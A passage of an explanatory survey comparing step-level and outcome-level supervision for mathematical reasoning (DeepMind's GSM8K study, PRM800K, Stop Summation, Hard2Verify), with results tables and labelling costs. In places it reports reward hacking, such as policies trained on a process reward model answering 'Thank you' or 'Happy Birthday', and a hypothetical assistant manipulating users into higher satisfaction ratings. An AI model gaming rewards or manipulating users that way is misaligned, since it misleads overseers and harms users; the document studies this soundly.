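The policy was a language model with 70 billion parameters. Some versions were first trained to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, while others had only five worked examples in their prompt. Uesato and colleagues count this imitation as feedback on the process because the policy learns from every line of a solution that a person wrote.

All further training used a method called expert iteration. The policy writes many attempts, a selection rule keeps the good ones, the policy learns to imitate those, and the cycle repeats. Bad attempts drop out without any penalty, which makes the method simpler than the PPO used for InstructGPT. The researchers compared three selection rules:

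- **Final-answer RL:** the policy writes 96 solutions to a problem, and a program picks from those with the right answer.
- **ORM-RL:** the policy writes 96 solutions, and the one with the highest ORM score is kept.
- **PRM-RL:** the policy writes 96 candidates for the next step only. The candidate with the highest PRM score becomes part of the solution, and the policy continues from there until it gives an answer or reaches 15 steps.

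In PRM-RL, each step is a separate episode. Suppose the policy has reached "60 rolls to sell", and 60 of its candidates for the next step give 15 bags while 36 give 16. If the PRM scores these at 0.95 and 0.10, a 15-bag candidate is selected, and the policy later learns to imitate it. Steps 4 and 5 can't change that choice. This solves the credit assignment problem if the PRM's scores are right.

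Step-by-step selection can fail when all 96 candidates make the same mistake, because the search cannot go back to an earlier step. On test problems, it gave 1 point more final-answer error with the PRM and 3 points more with the ORM than choosing among complete solutions. For testing, the researchers therefore had each policy write 96 complete solutions. They added up the reward model's scores for each final answer, took the answer with the highest total, and then took the best-scoring solution that led to it. Without a reward model, they took the most common answer and a random solution that reached it.

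### Similar answers, different reasoning

For each of ten models, two graders checked about 200 solutions with correct final answers. The trace error in the table is the share of solutions each grader rejected, averaged over the two graders. The range in brackets runs from the share that both rejected to the share that at least one rejected.

| Start | Further training | Selection on test problems | Final-answer error | Trace error |
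|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions | Final-answer RL | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Five examples | Final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples | ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
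| Human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions | Final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Human solutions | ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions | PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Imitating human solutions led to only slightly more correct final answers than learning from final answers did. Without a reward model, the policy that imitated human solutions got 22.3% of the problems wrong, and the one that learned from final answers got 23.5% wrong. People had to supply hundreds of tokens per problem for the written solutions, but only one to four for the final answers.

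Uesato and colleagues report a larger gap in trace errors. The lowest rate for a model trained directly on final answers was 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for PRM-RL and 3.4% for ORM-RL. They conclude that sound reasoning requires either feedback on the process or a reward model that imitates that feedback.

But their table also contains a better result for final-answer training, a trace error of 3.7% for a policy that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers. The model with 12.4% had started from five examples, so it differs from PRM-RL in its starting point as well as its reward. Among the policies that started from human solutions and used a reward model for selection, the three kinds of training gave 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8%, a difference of less than one solution in 200. Among the policies that started from five examples, though, replacing the final-answer check with an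 ORM reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

The clearest improvements therefore came from imitating human solutions and from using a reward model to select among generated solutions. An ORM was nearly as good at selecting as a PRM. Reinforcement learning on the graders' step labels did not visibly improve the reasoning further. Lightman and colleagues, who later collected 800,000 step labels on competition mathematics, attribute the similar final-answer results of outcome and step feedback to the small number of step labels in DeepMind's study.

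There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar results on short problems. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover the possible solutions well enough, reinforcement learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. If that factor were the square of the number of steps, it would be 25 for a five-step problem and 2,500 for a fifty-step one, so results on GSM8K's short problems are weak evidence about long reasoning.

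Reward model scores also helped in choosing which problems to leave unanswered. When the policy that imitated human solutions skipped the 30% of problems whose best solutions had the lowest PRM scores, its error fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those it answered. Using the ORM gave about the same fivefold reduction. Neither reward model helped much on unfamiliar pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder set of competition problems, where the same policy got 67.6% wrong with a majority vote, 65.4% with the ORM and 67.7% with the PRM.

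### Why the ORM learned to check steps

An ORM learns from final-answer labels alone to predict, after each step, whether the complete solution will end in the right answer. Yet on the solutions that people had checked, its predictions agreed with the graders' step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels only 77% of the time.

The baker's problem shows how this can happen. The solution ends in $38, so the ORM's training label is "incorrect" for all five steps. But step 1 contains no sign of the later mistake. If most solutions that begin this way reach the right answer, the ORM will predict "correct" after step 1, and again after step 2. From "16 bags" onward it will predict "incorrect". Its predictions then match all five step labels but only three of the labels it was trained on.

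This cannot be the whole explanation, because the ORM's predictions also matched the step labels better than the final-answer labels when the researchers looked only at the last step. There, the two kinds of label differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM finds it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. To reject $38 without looking at the steps, it would have to calculate the correct answer, $35. Cobbe and colleagues had suggested something similar a year earlier. Their reward model eventually did better when it made a prediction after every token than when it judged only the complete solution, perhaps because this made it assess the reasoning throughout.

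The trace errors support the same conclusion. They are counted only among solutions with right answers, so a reward model that merely recognised right answers could not reduce them. Selecting solutions with the ORM cut them from 11.4% to 4.4%.

Uesato and colleagues doubt that this would happen in other fields. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers mostly rewards right steps. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. They give the example of an assistant that manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction. An ORM trained on such reports would learn to score manipulation highly, and its training labels would not correct this.

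Later results support the doubt. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trained models to judge solutions and rewarded them only for judging the outcome correctly. One model's score for finding the first error in mathematics rose from 60 to 85 out of 100. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 44% to 49%. An agent may fail because it left something out, in which case none of the steps it took is clearly wrong.

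GSM8K is a favourable case even within mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training mark the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems. On the hardest set, then, about half of the solutions an ORM would learn to call correct contain an error.

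The link between steps and answers may be weaker still in models trained to reason at length. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that wrong steps in these models' traces seldom affect the final answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning about supplied texts, 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. Some models corrected their errors, while others relied on memorised facts.

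### Face masks, boats and bread

To illustrate trace errors, Uesato and colleagues chose a bad solution from the policy that started from five examples and trained on final answers. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days?

The model first correctly calculates 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and answers 12, which is also correct. The problem requires this multiplication, but the model's reason for it is nonsense.

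Final-answer RL keeps this solution and trains the policy to imitate it, including the two-day day. A grader would mark the second step as wrong, and if the PRM had learned to tell the difference, PRM-RL would favour a candidate that gave a sensible reason. A reward for progress would not help, because the step leads to the right answer. The faulty sentence makes the solution useless to a pupil who wants to learn the method, though it does no harm if someone only needs to buy masks.

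The study also prints five randomly chosen trace errors from the same model. In one, a boat takes on water as its owner rows to shore. The model concludes that the boat has taken on 1.6 litres, then gives the correct final answer, 16. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) calls this pattern a "miracle step", where the derivation fails but the right result appears anyway.

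In another example, a baker wanted to sell 120 crates of bread but sold only 65, which is 55 short. The model wrongly adds up the sales as 55, subtracts them from 120 to get 65, mistakes this for the number sold, and subtracts again. The two errors cancel, so its final answer of 55 is correct.

Two of the five cases are less convincing. In one, a grader marked a line as wrong because of a tiny rounding error in the calculator's notation, although the stated result, $6, was correct. In the other, a blank line before the answer led the grader to reject a solution that the researchers write they would have accepted. Five cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that the trace error rates include some disputes about presentation.

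Whether a solution counts as correct also depends on the grading rules. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let graders ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer, but told them to reject solutions that skipped essential steps. Under those rules, the rounding error would probably pass, while a correct solution that left out essential steps would fail.

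### Where graders stopped agreeing

On the training data, the graders agreed about the first incorrect step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. These figures slightly overstate agreement because the researchers had used the same solutions to remove unreliable graders. On the evaluation solutions with correct final answers, the graders agreed 87% of the time about whether all the reasoning was correct, but kappa was only 0.34.

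Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of solution being graded. A solution with a wrong final answer often contains one obvious mistake, and a grader who knows that the baker earned $35 and sees $38 knows to look for it. When the final answer is right, the grader has no such warning, and any fault may be as slight as a badly worded sentence.

The ranges in the table show how this affects the results. Averaged over the ten models, both graders rejected 2.4% of the solutions and at least one rejected 13.6%. So of the solutions that at least one grader rejected, fewer than one in five were rejected by both. The model with the lowest trace error, 3.4%, had no solution that both graders rejected, so its score comes entirely from solutions that one grader accepted and the other rejected.

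The gap between 12.4% and 3.8% is still too large to be chance, if the graders were equally strict with both models. With 200 solutions per model, the 8.6-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way from sampling alone. But if a solution counted as having a trace error only when both graders said so, the rates would be 2.1% and 0.5%, or about four solutions for one model and one for the other.

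A program can already identify solutions with wrong answers, so human judgement is most valuable for faulty solutions with right answers. These graders agreed least on those solutions, which is a problem for step labels in general.

Harder material also makes it difficult to agree on where an error is. In a pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators checked 18 solutions to advanced physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% when steps one apart counted as agreement. The largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which the model tries an approach and drops it. In the main study, 24 of 154 solutions with correct answers contained an error.

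### Corrections that the model could not use

At first, Uesato and colleagues also asked graders to write a correct version of the faulty step. This would have given the policy a correct step to imitate as well as a label marking the error, but they found it hard to explain the task precisely enough.

Some graders put the result before the calculation. In the baker's problem, a grader might write "15 bags, because 60 ÷ 4 = 15". A person can read that easily, but a model writes from left to right, so it would have to produce 15 before doing the division.

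Other graders stayed too close to the reference solution. Suppose a model correctly works out that all 72 rolls would fill 18 bags, but then calculates that the staff's 12 rolls would fill 4. The grader should change the 4 to 3. A grader following the reference might instead write that 60 rolls are left to sell, which is true but doesn't fit the model's approach.

The researchers also couldn't measure agreement on written corrections as easily as on marks for a step, either among graders or between graders and themselves, because two people can write different corrections that are both right.

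## PRM800K: 800,000 labels on competition mathematics

DeepMind's 9,856 step labels were too few to show whether such labels are worth the expense of collecting them. OpenAI collected about 80 times as many, on harder problems, and Lightman and colleagues published them in 2023 as PRM800K. A reward model trained on these labels picked out correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers. But OpenAI used both models only to choose among finished solutions, so the study could not show how training a policy with step rewards would affect it.

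The problems came from the MATH dataset. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk for OpenAI's online forum, Lightman (2023) places their difficulty between ordinary high-school course material and the American AMC competitions. A version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the solutions. The researchers had trained it further on mathematical text, and then on correct solutions with one step per line. Each step in PRM800K is therefore one line, and the model decided where each line ended.

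### Positive, neutral and negative

The published instructions call the positive, neutral and negative labels "Great", "Okay" and "Bad". A positive step has to be correct, fit what came before, add something useful and be easy to check, which means taking no more than about 30 seconds, with a calculator or a quick web search if necessary. If a grader would need pencil and paper, the step is negative even if it is true, because the model has not explained it well enough. A neutral step is correct and reasonable but contributes nothing, such as a restatement of the problem or a remark like "Good job!". False statements, gibberish, obvious dead ends and reasoning that goes in circles are all negative.

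The labels therefore reflect how quickly a person can follow a step as well as whether it is correct. Using them to reward a policy might make its reasoning more readable, but it would also discourage valid shortcuts that take a minute to confirm.

The instructions let labelers rate a reasonable attempt as positive even if it leads nowhere, unless the dead end is immediately obvious, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts. DeepMind's graders had to treat any step that the policy would need to undo as a major mistake. The same failed attempt could therefore be positive in PRM800K and the first major mistake in DeepMind's dataset.

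Some of the boundaries between labels depend on the grader's judgment. To find the last digit of 2^10000, a model might write out 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. The first few lines are positive because they help reveal the repeating pattern of last digits, 2, 4, 8, 6. If the model keeps going without identifying the pattern, the grader should switch to neutral because the new lines no longer make progress. According to the instructions, a grader might reasonably switch anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10, and need not be completely systematic.

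In another example, a model solving x² + x = 0 factors it as x(x + 1) = 0, writes that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0, and answers x = −1. Both steps before the answer are true, and graders could mark them positive. The answer is wrong because the model never returned to the case x = 0. Only the last line gets a negative label, although the fault is a missing line before it.

### What the graders knew

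Lightman says that the team ended up recruiting PhD students in mathematics and physics, who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's and earned slightly more than a teaching assistant would. OpenAI showed them the correct final answer because it could help them notice when they had misunderstood a problem. Uesato and colleagues had shown their graders a reference solution, but OpenAI withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing graders towards one method.

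DeepMind's graders, who also knew the answers, had agreed well with each other on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on solutions with right ones. Only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K reach the right answer, so most are of the kind that is easier to judge, and relatively few reach a right answer through bad reasoning.

### Two phases of collection

In phase 1, graders rated several possible versions of each step. If every version was negative, they could write their own. Otherwise the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive version, or from a neutral one if none was positive.

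This procedure was slow and produced repetitive labels. Many of the alternatives said nearly the same thing, and some solutions went through many neutral steps without making progress. Others had repeated negative steps, so a person had to intervene constantly. Phase 1 supplied about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final dataset, before OpenAI changed the procedure.

In phase 2, the model wrote complete solutions in advance, and graders worked through each one until they reached the first negative step. In one published record from January 2023, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, and the model's solution has 16 steps. The grader marked the first two neutral because they only restate the goal and propose factoring both numbers. The third step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000, so the grader marked it negative. The grader then rated four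 alternatives to that step and left the remaining 13 steps unlabeled.

The record gives the time spent as 4 minutes and 38 seconds. At that rate, the whole collection would have taken one person about 7,800 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. This one record may not be typical, and OpenAI has published neither the hours nor the total cost. Lightman calls the labels very expensive and says that the cost of human data grows in proportion to its quantity.

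Stopping at the first mistake also made step labels easier to compare with outcome labels. If a solution is correct, both kinds of label indicate that every step is right. If it is wrong, both indicate that it contains a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is.

Lightman and colleagues argue that collecting this extra information takes little extra work where no answer key exists, because a grader checking a solution has to read until the first mistake anyway and can then mark the place. This is a good argument when the task is a proof or legal analysis, but it does not apply to MATH, where a program can check the final answer without anyone reading the solution.

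### Screening and continuing checks

Before phase 2, every grader labelled solutions to 30 screening questions. In each solution, the researchers had marked the steps that a grader could reasonably call incorrect, and graders had to agree with these labels at least 75% of the time. In each of the ten rounds of phase 2, OpenAI mixed another 10 to 20 problems labelled this way into the ordinary work. It removed graders whose work had declined too much and used common mistakes to prepare teaching material for the others.

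OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. It excluded labels used for quality control and labels from tasks that graders could not complete, which left a training set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

These checks measure agreement with the researchers. Lightman and colleagues do not report how often two graders marked the same first mistake, so there is no kappa to compare with DeepMind's. *VersaPRM* (2025), which used a language model to label steps in many subjects, estimates that about 75% of its solutions are labelled correctly and calls this comparable to PRM800K. OpenAI's minimum screening score for hiring graders was also 75%, but that does not measure the accuracy of the finished dataset.

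### Choosing solutions that fool the reward model

OpenAI used active learning, in which the model in training helps to choose what people label next. Graders would otherwise waste time on solutions that the PRM would already reject, such as one that begins with 2 + 2 = 5. In each round, GPT-4 wrote many solutions, a program found those with wrong final answers, and graders received the ones that the current PRM scored highest. The PRM must have been mistaken about at least one step in each of these "convincing" wrong solutions. OpenAI then retrained the PRM on the new labels and began another round.

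Collecting a second large dataset without this selection would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated its benefit in a simulation. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers kept a fixed number for each problem: 80% were the most convincing wrong solutions, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The large PRM trained on PRM800K then labelled the steps in place of human graders. Labelling randomly chosen solutions took about 2.6 times as much data to reach the same performance. If the same ratio held for human labels, PRM800K's 800,000 labels would be as useful as about 2.1 million labels on randomly chosen solutions.

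That ratio does not quite describe what OpenAI did with its human graders. In the simulation, the small PRM that chose the solutions stayed the same throughout. When the researchers retrained it between rounds, as they had when collecting human labels, training became unstable and the results were no better. The simulation also counts labels without accounting for the time each one takes. People probably take longer to find a convincing mistake than an obvious one, and may be less likely to agree on it. The large PRM labels both at the same speed and always gives the same label.

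The largest simulated dataset used 200 of the 1,000 available solutions to each problem and did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because the selected solutions were too similar. Later work has looked for other ways to use fewer labels. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) selects solutions on which several versions of a PRM are uncertain. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trains a reward model to write out its checks, and with about 8,000 labels it beats PRMs trained on far more.

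### One score for a whole solution

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.25.

Multiplying the step scores makes sense because graders stopped at the first mistake, so the PRM mostly learned how likely a step is to be correct when all the steps before it are correct. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the whole solution is correct, even if the steps depend on one another.

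But the product penalises long solutions. Forty steps at 0.98 give only 0.45. A five-step solution scores higher, at 0.46, with four steps at 0.98 and one that the PRM rates as only 50% likely to be correct. Part of this penalty is fair, since a longer solution has more opportunities to go wrong, but it is unfair when the extra steps are harmless. Adding thirty restatements to the ten-step solution, each at 0.98, would lower its score from 0.82 to 0.45 without making it any less correct.

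Taking the lowest step score avoids this, since both the ten-step and the forty-step solutions would then get 0.98. The choice made little difference, however. OpenAI tried the product and the minimum, each with neutral steps counted as either positive or negative. The four versions solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the test problems, a difference of four problems out of 500. The product with neutral steps counted as positive did best. Since the results barely changed with how neutral steps were counted, the graders' difficulty in separating them from positive steps had almost no effect on the main result.

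### Results on MATH and on newer exams

For the main test, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model chose one solution per problem. The PRM chose a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did so for 72.4%, or 29 fewer problems, and taking the most common answer was correct for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

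The PRM could find correct solutions even when they were very rare. When asked to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, GPT-4 reached the right answer in only 0.1% of attempts, or about two out of 1,860. The PRM gave its highest score to a correct derivation that uses several trigonometric identities in an order that is hard to guess. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM, unlike the PRM, became slightly worse as it got more solutions to choose from, because a larger pool was more likely to include a wrong solution that the ORM scored too highly.

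The PRM also made mistakes, and in one case it accepted a wrong count by GPT-4. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice puts a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then puts a random ball from his bag into Alice's. GPT-4 had to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Of the 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges, it counted five that work, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him and can return either, so ten exchanges work and the answer is 1/3.

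MATH problems circulate online, and GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training. The researchers therefore also used recent AMC competition papers and Advanced Placement (AP) exams, all released after they assembled GPT-4's training data. American high-school students take AP exams for college credit. The researchers gave each method 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Most common answer |
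|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM led on every exam, including chemistry and physics, which its training labels did not cover. The ORM did worse than choosing the most common answer on all three AP exams, so it is a weak baseline there. On the AMC exams, where the ORM was useful, the PRM's lead was only 4 percentage points, or about three questions.

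These problems no longer challenge the best models. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, a policy with 7 billion parameters solves 86% to 87% of the same 500 MATH problems, with each answer chosen from eight solutions per problem instead of 1,860.

### Training both reward models on the same solutions

The comparison of the large PRM and ORM is flawed, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, because the two models were trained on entirely different sets of solutions. The ORM's set had 100 random solutions to each problem, more than ten times as many as the PRM's. The PRM's set consisted largely of wrong solutions chosen because they were hard to recognise as wrong. Training the ORM on that set alone would have been unfair in a different way, since nearly all the solutions would have been labelled incorrect. Adding PRM800K's solutions to the ORM's random ones did not improve the ORM.

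To remove these differences, they ran a second experiment with smaller models, whose original training had used about 200 times less computation than GPT-4's. A small model wrote up to 200 solutions to each problem. The researchers then trained three kinds of reward model on exactly the same solutions:

- **Final-answer labels:** a program checked whether each answer was right.
- **Outcome labels from the large PRM:** a solution counted as correct only if the large PRM accepted every step.
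- **Step labels from the large PRM:** the small model received a label for each step, up to and including the first one that the large PRM rejected.

The large PRM rejected a step if it gave a negative label a probability above 20%. The threshold was this low because the model tended to score steps too highly.

Training on step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, followed by outcome labels from the large PRM and then final-answer labels. Final-answer labels did worse than the large PRM's outcome labels because a final-answer check approves bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The large PRM provided both the step labels and its outcome labels for the same solutions, so the difference between their results measures the benefit of knowing where the first mistake is.

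This is the study's best evidence for step labels. A small number of step labels also gave about the same results as a large number of outcome labels, which fits DeepMind's earlier finding. But the simulated judge was perfectly consistent, unlike human graders. If two people often disagreed about where the first mistake was, step labels would lose some of their advantage, and this experiment cannot measure how much.

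### The claim of a negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. If a safer method makes a model less capable, competition may push developers not to use it. Lightman and colleagues wrote that their method had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better. They considered it safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas an outcome reward may favour any means of reaching the desired result.

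OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the study, limits the claim to "at least in the math domain". But it also describes the method as directly training the model to produce a chain of thought that humans endorse. The GPT-4 model that wrote the solutions was not trained on step rewards and stayed the same, so the study could not show whether such training makes a model's reasoning safer, more readable or more accurate.

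A post on the forum LessWrong, *improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objected that the experiments concern capabilities and connect to safety only by analogy. The objection is sound, because measuring an alignment tax requires showing both that a method makes a model safer and how that affects its performance. The study measured only how often the selected solution had the right final answer. It did not report how many of these solutions contained a trace error, which would have tested whether the PRM selected better reasoning as well as better answers.

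The evidence supports the narrower claim that, in mathematics, selecting solutions by the quality of their steps need not reduce the number of right answers and may increase it. That removes one reason to avoid the method, though the labels remain expensive.

### When PRM800K trained a policy

Two years later, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran the missing experiment in *Stop Summation*. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's labels and used its scores as rewards to train three small policies. They compared this with rewarding correct final answers, and with combining the two rewards when only a tenth of the problems had an answer key. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for the best saved version of each policy.

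| Policy | Before training | Answer rewards | Step rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Step rewards alone did about as well as answer rewards, and policies with step rewards reached the same accuracy in around 30% of the training time. Combining the two rewards did best. The largest gain over answer rewards was 5 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but almost all of it comes from one small competition test, on which accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the average difference is less than 1 point. The gains for the other two policies are spread more evenly across the tests.

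The results depended on how the researchers combined the step scores. Suppose the PRM gives the baker's five steps rewards of 0.9, 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, which gives 1.2, 0.3, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Training would encourage the first two steps of a failed solution. In the experiments, models learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without ever solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 Qwen2.5-Math-7B was less accurate than before training.

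Cheng and colleagues instead based the credit on the worst step. In the strict form of their rule, steps 1 to 3 each get −0.8 and the last two get 0, so a solution gains nothing from padding. But the rule also penalises steps 1 and 2, which are correct, so it loses some of the precise credit assignment that was supposed to justify paying for step labels.

Even with this rule, every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended in reward hacking, in which the policy earns high rewards without doing the task. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached that point at update 270. Policies began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step without information about whether more steps follow, so it did not penalize the missing solution. PRM800K's instructions may have contributed, since graders were supposed to mark harmless remarks as neutral, not negative. This caused no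 trouble in best-of-N because GPT-4 was not trained on the PRM's scores and so did not learn to submit greetings as solutions.

The human labels did not make the PRM more robust either. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares a PRM trained on PRM800K's labels with one trained on the same solutions, but with a language model's estimates of where the first mistake was instead of the human labels. When choosing among eight solutions, the two had average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%. When they were used as rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the PRM with human labels led to collapse in fewer than 50 updates, while training with the other continued to the end without signs of reward hacking. The researchers have not fully explained the difference.

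Outside mathematics, whether step rewards improve performance depends on how developers use them. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained AI agents to edit video, with an automated judge scoring their intermediate steps. Agents trained with a constant weight on the step reward did worse than agents trained on outcomes alone on all but one type of task. They kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a final edit. Lowering the weight to zero early in training lessened the problem.

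## Olympiad proofs: trained mathematicians mark every step

Unlike PRM800K's problems, most olympiad problems ask for a proof, which has no final answer for a program to check, so someone has to read the argument. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label every step of 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad problems. They used the labels to test verifiers, models that check reasoning, and did not train a policy. But rewarding each step of a proof would require the same kind of labels.

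### What the graders had to check

The researchers, at the software company Salesforce, took 80 problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. All the problems had become public since mid-2024. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of the time, each wrote one solution per problem and marked where every step began and ended. The researchers dropped 40 of the 240 solutions, some because the proof consisted of a few long, dense steps. The other 200 contain 1,860 steps, about nine each.

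The data company Turing supplied 52 graders, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. In a pilot, the researchers labelled three solutions themselves, went through examples with the graders and revised the instructions. Each solution then went to one grader for labelling, followed by three rounds of review. Graders had the official solution and could use the web, Python, Mathematica and language models.

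A step counted as correct only if it was true and followed from what came before. If it relied on a theorem, graders had to confirm that the theorem's conditions held. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation between polynomials held at a single point, then matched their coefficients as if it held everywhere. The graders rejected this. (x² and 2x both equal 4 when x is 2, but they are different polynomials.)

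If a proof covered one case and left the next to a similar argument, graders had to work out whether that argument held. OpenAI's graders could reject any step they would have needed pencil and paper to check. The Olympiad graders had to check such steps, which partly explains why the work took so long.

The mathematicians accepted 1,080 steps (58%) but only 42 complete solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, yet only 4 of its 72 proofs were correct throughout. Most solutions began well and went wrong after a few steps.

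### When a step rests on an earlier error

Pandit and colleagues gave no credit for a step that correctly uses an earlier wrong result, because a competition proof has to be right throughout to earn full marks. School examiners often do give credit for such steps. In the example from the paper's instructions, a model writes that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8. The second step also counts as incorrect, although 3 + 5 is 8.

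Under this rule, steps 3, 4 and 5 of the baker's problem are incorrect, as they were in DeepMind's labels. The two rules differ when parts of a solution are independent. Suppose a proof covers even numbers in steps 2 to 4 and odd numbers in steps 5 to 7, then combines the two cases in step 8. The only mistake is in step 2, and steps 3 and 4 depend on that step.

| Dataset | Step 1 | Step 2 | Steps 3–4 | Steps 5–7 | Step 8 |
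|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| PRM800K, phase 2 | Positive | Negative | No label | No label | No label |
| Hard2Verify | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect |

Only the Hard2Verify rule gives the policy credit for handling odd numbers correctly. To apply it, graders must read the whole proof and work out which steps depend on which. This takes more work than stopping at step 2, and graders have more to disagree about.

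The rule also gives the same label to new mistakes and inherited ones. Graders marked 780 steps incorrect in 158 faulty solutions, so at least 622 of these steps came after the first error. Some contain mistakes of their own, while others reason correctly from a false result. Penalising the second kind would discourage sound reasoning, but rewarding it would encourage a policy to carry on from a mistake. Separate labels would let a developer choose how to reward each kind.

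Omissions do not fit either rule well. If a proof skips a necessary case, no written step contains the fault, so the instructions require graders to mark the last step. A reward based on that label would penalise the last step instead of the point where the model should have considered the case.

Other projects have chosen a compromise. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), graders read past minor slips and recorded every issue up to the first fatal one.

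### Sixteen minutes per step

On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and some took up to four hours. For 200 solutions, this comes to 510 hours, which matches the paper's total of "over 500 hours".

Pandit and colleagues do not give a time per step, but if the total is taken as 500 hours, graders spent an average of 2.5 hours on each solution and roughly 16 minutes on each step. At that rate, 800,000 labels, as many as in PRM800K, would take one person about 215,000 hours, or roughly 110 years of full-time work. In the one timed record from PRM800K, the grader spent less than five minutes on a solution but stopped at the third of its 16 steps.

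A developer could reduce the total by skipping the reviews, which would bring 800,000 labels down to about 129,000 hours. Stopping at the first error would reduce it further. Fewer labels might also be enough, since the reward model in *Process Reward Models That Think* used about 8,000. That many labels on olympiad proofs would take around 2,150 hours, which a small team could manage in a few months.

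Finding qualified graders may be harder than finding time for the grading. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, had 48 people with PhD-level training spend more than 1,000 hours grading. It matched each grader to problems in the field in which they had published, so even a large pool of mathematicians contains only a few suitable graders for any one proof.

### Errors that passed three reviews

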